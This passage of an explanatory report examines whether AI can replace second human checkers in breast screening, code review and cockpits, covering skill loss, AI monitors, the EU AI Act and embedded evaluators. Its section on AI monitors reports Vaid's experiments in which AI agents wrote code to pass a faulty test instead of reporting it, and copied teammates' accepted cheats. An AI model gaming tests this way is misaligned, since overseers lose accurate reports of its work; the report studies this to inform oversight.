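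Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group than in the double-reading group, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the double-reading group, which brings the totals of known cancers to about 420 and 355. Two random groups of this size should have about the same number of cancers. Chance could account for part of the gap of 65, but probably not all of it, so the women in the double-reading group probably have some cancers that nobody has found yet.

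If those cancers turn up at the next screening, the AI group gained by having them treated earlier. If they grow too slowly to ever cause harm, finding them only led to unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues have reasons to expect mostly the first outcome. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and the number of lowest-grade tumors that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue did not increase. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Results from later screening rounds should show how much the women gained.

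### Why one reader with AI could match two

Radiologists and AI seem to make different mistakes, as the doctors and language models did in the research on written cases. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study of Norwegian mammograms, the AI gave its top score to about 45% of the interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening. If the top score covers about a tenth of examinations, as it was meant to in MASAI, random selection would have flagged only about 10% of these cancers. The older of the two AI versions in the study gave a score below 10 to about 13% of the cancers that radiologists did find. In MASAI, a single reader was responsible for finding such cancers.

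The radiologists in MASAI had instructions to recall women the AI ranked in about the top 1% of risk, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. By contrast, the students in Skitka's flight simulation followed most of their aid's wrong instructions. The radiologists were much more experienced at their task. Fourteen of the 16 had read screening mammograms for more than five years, and 11 read over 5,000 examinations a year.

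The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the risk scores, hoping they would search harder when the score was high and raise fewer false alarms when it was low. But a radiologist who sees a low score might also search less hard and miss a cancer that the AI missed. Radiologists with AI found 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared with 40 in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, but a program that adopts AI should monitor it, because the total number of cancers found can rise even if detection of one type falls.

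*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading, but it does not reduce the number of readings because two radiologists still read every examination.

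However, separate opinions may not always be best. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which one reader plus AI found only 4–5% more cancers than two readers. They think MASAI's larger gain might come from its different software or from the information radiologists saw while reading. If the information explains the gain, a strictly blinded check would have found fewer cancers.

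MASAI is the strongest evidence so far for replacing a second person. The task is narrow because the reader looks at one kind of image and decides whether to recall the woman. The outcomes become known, since biopsies show which recalled women have cancer and registries later reveal many of the cancers that readers missed. Assignment was random, so the AI group's better results were not just due to differences in its women or clinics. The expert panel also cites studies without random assignment in which detection rose by 17% and 18%.

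The second reader also did little besides reading, so AI had little else to replace. Radiologists still met to discuss hard cases about as often, holding consensus meetings about 3.8% of the time with AI and 3.7% without it. They could still learn from each other in these meetings after most second readings were dropped, but nobody measured what they learned.

The trial took place in one country with unusually low recall rates and used one AI product. The radiologists also rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read, so they read without AI about half of the time. This kept them in practice, but a program that used AI for everyone would not, and doctors may lose skill when they always have help. The trial showed no sign of decline over its 20 months. The increase in detection was 20% for the first 80,000 women and 29% for the whole trial, so it must have been much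 larger for the last quarter of the women. The radiologists may have been learning to work with the AI, or the difference may be due to chance.

### What code review is for

In software, the second check is usually a pull request review, in which a colleague reads proposed changes before they become part of the program. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to formal inspections, which Michael Fagan described in 1976. A trained moderator led a small team through the code in a meeting, using written checklists. Fagan reported that inspections could find most errors before testing began, in some cases up to 80%.

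In the 1990s, Lawrence Votta found that software reviewers spotted most defects while preparing alone, not in the review meeting. Another study found no significant difference in the defects teams caught with and without meetings. Many teams switched to reviewing by email and later in web tools, where people comment when they have time.

Code review both finds defects and spreads knowledge of the code, and a 2013 paper by Bacchelli and Bird is a standard reference for this view. The loss here was mostly in spreading knowledge. In the online shop, the review that caught Tom's early rounding also taught Olek whom to ask about billing, which a comment from an AI reviewer would not have done.

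This makes code review harder to replace than a second reading of a mammogram. A radiologist loses very little by never seeing a particular healthy woman's images, but programmers can't fix code they have never seen in an emergency, or notice when a later change breaks it.

### Twice the output, half the comments

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer completed. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers compared developers with themselves before they adopted AI and with colleagues in the same months, and estimated that each person's own AI use multiplied their output by about 1.5.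 The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, so the researchers could not tell how much of it came from AI.

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The table shows these percentages as rough counts, scaled so that the company's earlier output equals 100 pull requests.

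| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With an automated review | 19 | 260 |
| With a human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Without any human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests in total than before, and each reviewer commented on about as many. But the number of changes that no colleague reviewed rose ninefold, and reviewers handled much of the extra load by approving changes without comment.

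He and colleagues found that human reviewers covered AI-written changes about as often as other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written ones drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval. This fits Chen and Stratton's finding that reviews drew more comments after firms adopted AI agents. Reviewers seem to have plenty to say about the AI-written changes they look at, but many changes, AI-written or not, no longer get a human review.

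### Errors that nobody reverts

Reverting a change means undoing it after release, usually because it broke something. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly at He and colleagues' company as output doubled. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence of how many errors got through, because reverts include only errors that somebody noticed, as did the hospital error rates that Edmondson studied.

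The share of changes that are reverted can stay the same whether review gets better or worse at catching mistakes. A hypothetical company used to make 1,000 changes a month, 50 of them with a serious mistake. Reviewers caught 30 of the mistakes, and customers or engineers later noticed 10 of the other 20 and had those changes reverted, so the revert rate was 1%. The company now makes 2,000 changes a month, 100 of them with a serious mistake. If reviewers catch only 40 of the mistakes and people later notice 20 of the other 60, the revert rate is still 1%, although three times as many mistakes get through review. If an AI reviewer helps catch 80 and people later notice all of the other 20, the revert rate is also 1%, but no more mistakes get through review than before.

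Tom's early rounding would probably not have led to a revert. An invoice that is a cent out does not stop the shop from working, and an engineer who noticed the error months later would fix the rounding and keep the rest of the discount feature. He et al. say that counting reverts misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

They also looked at bug fixes, which could reveal some of these errors. Fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, while all pull requests rose 1.8 times. The new code may have had more bugs, or developers may finally have had time to fix old ones, and the researchers had no records to distinguish the two. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same collection of code than to open a new feature there. This is some evidence against a large increase in new bugs, though it would miss fixes made by someone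 else or after the two weeks.

Whether AI reviewers make up for the lost human attention depends on what they find. Kamalı and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people with AI help found more low-severity problems but not more high-severity ones. Current models are considerably better at finding bugs, so this may no longer be true.

### Who still knows the code

Human reviewers are commenting less at other organizations too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on pull requests with traceable AI use as they had on pull requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on other pull requests.

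Part of the fall may come from longer changes. At He and colleagues' company, the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Even if reviewers wrote the same number of comments on each one, that growth would reduce comments per line to 57% of the old rate. Some of the pull requests without traceable AI use probably also involved AI. But an increase in length like this one would not explain the whole drop. The share of pull requests that a colleague reviewed fell less. It stayed at about 80% for those without traceable AI use and was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with it.

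In open-source projects, reviewers may be giving the least attention to the people who know the code least. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects closed most AI-assisted pull requests without an explicit review. Without AI, contributors who don't own the code they are changing usually wait longer for approval. With AI, they got approval faster and with less scrutiny than even core members. These contributors also submitted about two thirds of the AI-assisted pull requests. Their changes may have been small and safe, which would justify a quick look. If not, newcomers are missing questions they would learn from, and experts aren't finding out who is working on their code.

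An expert's questions are also less useful if the code's author can't answer them. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, analyzed 1,154 posts from 2025 in which developers discussed poor AI-generated work. One reviewer felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Another asked a colleague what their code did, and the colleague did not know. Review normally passes knowledge from the author to the reviewer, so if the author doesn't understand the code, the team can approve a change that none of its members understand.

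Baltes and colleagues searched for the phrase "AI slop", so they mostly found posts by unhappy people, which can't show how common these problems are. The posts also describe remedies. Some teams limit the size of pull requests, and some ask authors to talk a reviewer through the code. A walkthrough would quickly reveal whether Tom understands his own change, and Ines would learn about it from him. But this takes two people's time, and a company with three times as many pull requests would have time to do it for only some of them.

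AI could also help knowledge spread. He and colleagues found that managers, many of whom had written little code, increased their output more than any other group, which suggests that AI lets people work on code they used to avoid. But neither they nor the other researchers tested what developers knew about the code or about each other.

### One pilot at the controls

European rules require two pilots on large passenger aircraft. To carry fewer pilots on long flights, aircraft manufacturers have proposed "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether this could be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit.

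Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that equivalent safety with one pilot at the controls "can currently not be demonstrated". They drew on earlier research, interviews, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments, and considered situations such as a fuel leak, an engine failure or a storm ahead. They could not judge how well the systems meant to support the lone pilot would work, because the manufacturers had not given them details. They did not conclude that flying with one pilot had proved more dangerous.

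The report gives the researchers' views, not EASA's official position, but EASA reached a similar conclusion. AINonline's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before it recommends going ahead with a single pilot. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that the agency wants flight decks that can manage workload and monitor the pilot's health, among other things, before it considers new rules for extended minimum-crew operations.

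Cross-checking was one of the second pilot's hardest jobs to replace. Rutten and colleagues thought aircraft systems could check some predictable tasks, perhaps including whether the pilot has entered the altitude that air traffic control assigned. They saw no way for the technology of the time to check every decision, including how to get around a storm or where to land with a sick passenger. A lone pilot would have to check those decisions without help, and would probably find the same reasons convincing the second time.

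In one of the simulator sessions, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency in the cabin chose the wrong airport to divert to. The mistake went uncaught until the second pilot came back and the two went through the facts, options and risks together. This is a single case, and two pilots might have made the same mistake if both had been there from the start. A current AI assistant could probably have questioned the choice too, but a regulator would want to know how reliably it does so in rare emergencies.

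A second pilot also watches the first one. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect everything another pilot can, such as odd behavior, sweating or a change in skin color. A cabin crew member could look in every 15 minutes or so, but would often notice a problem later than someone in the next seat. The risk is realistic, since 80% of the crews in one experiment reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

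The sleeping pilot also loses track of the flight. People can take up to 35 minutes to think clearly again after waking, and crews whose rest period ended early said it was hard to come together as a team. Researchers who study all-human teams would say the crews' shared mental model was out of date. A good briefing might fix much of this, but the crews were not given a procedure for one. They dealt with an engine fire about as well as crews without an interrupted rest period, but the experiment was small, and the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started.

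European guidance already lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes during a flight while the other flies. The manufacturers' proposal would extend this to two hours or more, so the disagreement is partly about how long a crew can safely go without a second check.

A randomized trial like MASAI could not settle whether long periods with one pilot in the cockpit are as safe as having two. MASAI had about 90 interval cancers in each group, barely enough to rule out a 20% increase. If serious accidents happened once in a million flights, reaching 90 per group would take 90 million flights with two pilots and another 90 million with long periods of one. Nobody would accept the experiment even if it were practical. Regulators have to rely on simulators and on reasoning about what could go wrong, and both make it easier to find a gap in safety than to prove there is none.

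### What the second person was doing

| | Breast screening | Software review | Cockpit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers measured | Cancers found, interval cancers, false alarms and readings | Output, review activity, reverts and some later fixes | Workload, fatigue and performance in simulators |
| When errors show up | At once if a biopsy follows, within about two years for interval cancers, later for slow-growing ones | Within minutes for a crash, after months or never for a wrong cent | Often within minutes, but serious ones are too rare to count |
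| What the second person did besides checking | Took part in consensus meetings, which continued | Learned the code and taught others about it | Shared the work, watched the other pilot's condition and kept track of the flight |

The more a second person did besides checking, the less AI's success at catching errors shows that it can replace them. In breast screening, error counts measure most of the second reader's job. But a software company could catch every bug with AI and still find two years later that only one person can explain the billing system. Rutten and colleagues listed the second pilot's other jobs, which is one reason their conclusion is more cautious than the MASAI researchers'.

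The three fields also differed in the evidence they required before reducing human checks. In breast screening, most second readings in the AI group were dropped within a trial that would have revealed a large increase in missed cancers. In the cockpit, the second pilot stays until somebody shows that flights are as safe without one. At the company He and colleagues studied, human review shrank because there was too much to review, and the researchers measured the effects afterwards. Late in the study, the company also began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

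A software company could borrow MASAI's method and use a risk score to decide whether a change needs two human reviewers, one or none. But the breast-screening score had been calibrated so that roughly a tenth of examinations fell into each risk group, and researchers could check it against thousands of known cancers. Few companies have a comparable record of harmful code changes. A score trained on past reverts would rate Tom's rounding as safe, because nobody reverts a change over a missing cent. It also wouldn't account for whether Olek, or anyone besides Marta, needed to read the change to keep up with billing.

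## Whether human oversight can last when teams rely on AI

A company can use a risk score to decide which changes need a human reviewer today and still have nobody able to review such changes in five years.

Suppose by then an AI system writes nearly all of the online shop's code, and it adds a discount that breaks a tax rule. Priya will catch this only if she still understands billing well enough to judge code she didn't write. If Ines sees it first, she has to know that Priya is the person to ask. Having a second AI system review the code helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake about the tax rule. Whoever notices the mistake must also be willing to delay a release that two AI systems have approved.

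A team can get slightly worse at each step of catching mistakes without anyone being alarmed. If people notice 90% of the AI's serious mistakes, take 90% of those to someone who can judge them, and stop the release in 90% of those cases, they stop about 73% of all the serious mistakes. If each figure falls to 80%, they stop about 51%, and nearly twice as many mistakes get through.

### Losing a skill, or never learning it

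The best-known evidence that people lose skill when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced such a system. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

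*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points as the plausible range for this drop. It found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss. Budzyń and colleagues did not assign AI at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the drop. For example, doctors might have used the new AI mainly for patients who were likely to have adenomas, which would leave fewer adenomas to find in the examinations without AI.

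In Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting loss of skill. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
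| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss of skill may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If skill returns once doctors stop using AI, a hospital could cope with a long breakdown of its AI system. That would be less reassuring for a hospital that uses AI every day and needs its doctors to notice the AI's mistakes.

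The Norwegian results also do not rule out a real loss. The plausible range for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish results. These doctors had gained nothing from the AI, so they may have paid it little attention and kept searching as before. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss.

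Other studies are more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI held steady for three years after AI was introduced. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors. A loss of skill is plausible, but the findings conflict too much to show how large or common it is.

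Experienced people may lose skills by relying on AI, and beginners may never acquire them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 mostly junior software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz soon afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, and the AI group had not finished the task significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which is much of what checking an AI's code requires. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who just had it write the code, though they may already have been keener to learn.

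The effect probably depends on whether the person or the AI does the exercise. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which access to a GPT-4 tutor raised about 1,000 high-school students' scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. In another trial, 968 people practiced empathic communication themselves while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. If Tom writes the tax code and the assistant criticizes it, he may learn more than he would alone. But these trials cover different skills, and neither shows what people can still do after years of working with AI.

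### When a whole team loses skill

A team can still catch most errors when each member becomes somewhat worse at finding them. If three independent reviewers each find 70% of errors, together they miss 2.7%. If each finds only 60%, together they miss 6.4%. The team's misses more than double, while a single reviewer's would rise by only a third, from 30% to 40%.

The team is much worse off if everyone loses the same skill. Suppose each of four engineers has a 50% chance of losing the ability to judge billing code over five years. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that all four lose it is about 6%. If they share a cause, such as the AI taking over billing, that chance could be as high as 50%. An AI assistant is most likely to take over the tasks it does well, which are the same for everyone.

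Oversight may also weaken as new members replace senior ones. Navigators on a ship's bridge could catch bad bearings because they had once taken bearings themselves. If an AI does the junior work, future senior members will not have that experience. They will also have had fewer chances to learn from older colleagues if they ask the AI instead, as Anthropic's own engineers reported doing.

A directory of who knows what could also hide the loss. Everyone else in the shop may correctly remember that Priya is the billing expert but not realize that she has stopped reading billing code. They would then bring her their doubts, and she would reassure them.

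All of this is inferred from how individuals behave, since the colonoscopy and coding studies tested people one at a time. Researchers have barely tested whether teams lose the ability to catch errors as their members lose skill. Teams might compensate, for example by keeping one or two people in practice, but they might also fail to notice that they need to.

### Whether AI monitors can do the checking

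All this matters less if AI monitors catch more errors than the people they replace. In breast screening, one radiologist with AI found more cancers than two without it. AI can also check far more material than people can read.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message that people had sent in the chats for misuse. A person reading one chat a minute would have needed more than 1,000 working years to get through them all. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test its safeguards. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

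But people still have to judge the monitor. Staff can find its false alarms by reading the transcripts it flagged, although to find what it missed, they would have to read transcripts it passed. If they read 300 of those at random and found nothing harmful, they could be fairly confident that less than 1% were harmful, but 1% of 133 million is 1.3 million. They would learn more by adding known harmful transcripts to those the monitor checks and counting how many it flagged. Someone would need enough expertise to write realistic ones.

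A second AI monitor may not solve the problem, since the errors of better models tend to overlap more. AI systems can also influence each other, as *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) showed in 17 experiments, most of which used a single OpenAI model. AI agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The agents were told to report any task they could not complete and not to write code just to satisfy the test. An automatic check labeled any code that passed the visible tests as accepted.

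When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, but 94% did when they could see in their team's shared record that the check had accepted a teammate's cheat. A single accepted cheat produced most of this increase.

Vaid also had an AI reviewer read the code, and it approved only one of 172 cheats, even though it was the same model as the agents it checked. But catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading while they stayed in the record. Nearly all were labeled as rejected, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

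The experiments mostly tested agents that do the work rather than check it. They don't show that an AI reviewer becomes more lenient after seeing other reviewers approve a cheat, which would be a more direct example of checkers failing together. The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

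Objections helped most when they came early. In one experiment, an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat that named the faulty test and the rule. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label in the record, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted. In another experiment, a note that auditors had since overturned the approval reduced the share of agents that copied the cheat from 96% to 68%. If AI systems at work behave similarly, a person who finds a bad change a week after it was made may have to look for copies of it as well as fix the original.

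The case for AI monitors is strong for narrow tasks with clear outcomes, and a company may be right to let them do most of the checking. It then needs fewer people who can check, but they must be very good at it, because the errors that reach them will be the ones the monitors missed. These people will also get little practice, so the evidence on skill loss still matters.

### Article 14 and the two-person rule

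The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, education and policing. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The system's design and instructions must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

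Being aware of automation bias may not be enough. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flight simulation, people trained to avoid it missed as many of the problems that the aid failed to report as untrained people did. Overseers also need training, knowledge of AI and the authority to act on a doubt, as IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not set a test of whether overseers stay competent over the years.

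A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exemption could cover many of the cases where a false match does the most harm.

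An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. A table from the business federation FEDIL lists biometrics among the systems affected.

How much a second verifier adds depends on what the two verifiers look at and how they decide. Suppose a system produces 100 false matches, and each verifier wrongly confirms 20 of them. If their mistakes are independent, both confirm only four. But a false match usually involves two people who look alike, and a resemblance that fools one verifier will often fool the other. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.6, both confirm about 14. If the second verifier always agrees with the first, both confirm all 20.

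The word "separately" suggests that each person must reach their own verdict, but Article 14 does not explicitly forbid the second person from seeing the first one's answer. An explanatory passage of the Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that the two may work for the same organization and that one may be the system's operator. Both could therefore sit at the same screen, looking at the same pair of pictures and the same match score.

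The second check would add much more if the second person could not see the score or the first person's verdict, or if they used other evidence, such as an identity document. Even then, the rule covers only matches the system reports, so the two people have nothing to verify when the system fails to recognize someone on the list.

### Measures that could keep people able to check

Having people judge before they see the AI's answer has the best evidence behind it. Cymek's blinded inspectors did not loaf, and combining separate human and AI judgments by a fixed rule beat the usual practice of showing people the AI's advice. However, the few forecasters who used AI only to check a first guess did poorly. All this evidence is about accuracy when the judgment is made. Having to search for themselves probably also keeps people in practice, but nobody has followed them for years to find out. Judging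 every case twice takes a lot of work, so a team could do it for one case in ten.

Working without AI for a time might preserve a skill, but researchers have not tested a schedule for it. The Norwegian doctors worked without AI for months and did not do significantly worse than before they had it. The radiologists in the Swedish screening trial read about half their images without AI, and the trial showed no sign of decline. But the Polish doctors also performed some examinations without AI, and they found fewer adenomas in those examinations, so an occasional day without AI may not be enough to preserve the skill.

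Such periods can also harm the people the work is for. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp in about eight more examinations per 100 while they used AI than before they had it. Doctors could practice more safely on recorded examinations with known results, and engineers could review old changes whose mistakes have since been found. That would also give them feedback, which they rarely get from ordinary work.

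A team can also add AI answers to its shared records. After Tom asks the assistant about rounding, he could post the question and answer in the shared channel, where Marta can correct it and Olek can read it. This takes little effort and lets colleagues learn some of what they used to overhear, but the evidence for it is limited. Chow and colleagues found that people were more willing to ask for help after imagining that AI was used where colleagues could see it, but they did not test whether anyone learned who knows what.

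Vaid's experiments give teams a reason to be careful about what they put in the record, at least if AI agents read it. If Tom posts a wrong answer and the shop's agents treat it as accepted practice, they may copy it into every invoice. The team could mark which answers a person has confirmed, and remove wrong answers from what the agents can read instead of just labeling them as wrong. Removal is a sensible precaution, but its effect is not yet known, and Vaid suggests it as a subject for future research.

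Oversight could include outside evaluators, whose careers don't depend on the company they check. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access much like an employee's. Its conditions for evaluators include expertise and independence, which rules out holding shares in the company. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six people from METR had moved in and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

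OpenAI followed in November 2026, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

Outsiders used to test models mostly just before release, which is the argument for putting evaluators inside a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught some recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research stands to gain from embedding evaluators, but the point is sound, because evaluators can only catch what happens while they are checking.

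METR's work at Anthropic shows that outside evaluators will disagree with the companies they evaluate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. However, readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that it could help other AI developers move faster. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

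Outside assessors also lack the knowledge of who knows what that employees build up over years. At OpenAI, the assessors cannot read employees' internal messages to each other, and Apollo Research must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

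Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition that Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. That right is valuable because readers at least learn where the check was incomplete.

These programs are a promising source of independent judgment and of people ready to object. But nobody has measured how many errors embedded evaluators catch that employees miss, and a visit of six weeks or four months is short compared with the years that oversight has to last. A company that let its own staff's skills decline because evaluators were present could end up with weaker oversight than before.

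### Measuring whether the capacity lasts

A company that wants to know whether its employees can still oversee AI has to test them, because everyday work reveals only the errors that somebody notices. It can plant errors in the work and count how many they catch, and it can quiz them on what each of their teammates knows.

In the shop, someone would slip faulty changes into the normal reviews, keep a list of them, and, before release, remove any the team had not fixed. For each one, they would record whether anyone noticed it, whether that person told someone who could judge it, and whether the team fixed it. These records would show whether a team has stopped noticing errors or notices as many as before but increasingly takes them to the wrong person. Some of the changes should come with a confident explanation from the AI, to test whether people are willing to contradict it.

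The shop would have to run the test with the assistant to see how safe the releases are now, and without it to see what people could still catch if the assistant were wrong. If the shop ran the test only with the assistant, it could easily see that score rise and miss a fall in what people catch without it.

The test needs more planted errors than most people would guess. To detect a fall in the share caught from p₁ to p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real fall, the number of planted errors needed in each period is roughly

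n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 91% to 80%, the formula gives about 157 planted errors, and a slightly more exact version gives 160. With only 20 planted errors, a team that catches 91% would miss about two on average and a team that catches 80% would miss four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A small company can't plant 160 errors every quarter without filling its reviews with them. It could plant 40 a quarter and compare whole years, but a decline might then go undetected for a long time. It could also settle for detecting only large declines, since detecting a fall from 91% to 60% takes only about 30 errors per period. Large companies could pool results across teams, but a good average could hide one team that has entirely lost the ability to catch errors.

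The Norwegian trial's planners aimed for 688 examinations per phase in each group to detect a change from 30% to 35%, but the same formula gives nearly 1,400. The experienced doctors performed between 1,045 and 1,088 in each phase and the less experienced ones between 476 and 678, so the trial could well have missed a change of that size.

Planted errors also have to resemble the mistakes the AI makes. If the shop asks its own AI to invent them, it may get only mistakes that the AI can already avoid. Real mistakes that went unnoticed for a long time are a better source, as long as the reviewers don't remember them. Staff should know about the tests, or they may feel tricked and become less willing to admit what they missed.

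A directory quiz takes much less effort. Each engineer writes down whom they would ask about a dozen topics, such as refunds or a tax office's new rule, and someone compares the answers with who can solve a problem on each topic. Job titles can't serve as the answer key, because Priya may be the official billing expert and no longer understand the code. The shop should count blanks and wrong names separately, because someone who leaves a blank will probably ask around, while someone who writes "Olek" may ask him and believe an answer that is years out of date.

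The engineers could then retake the quiz with the assistant's help, which would show how much they depend on it to find the right person.
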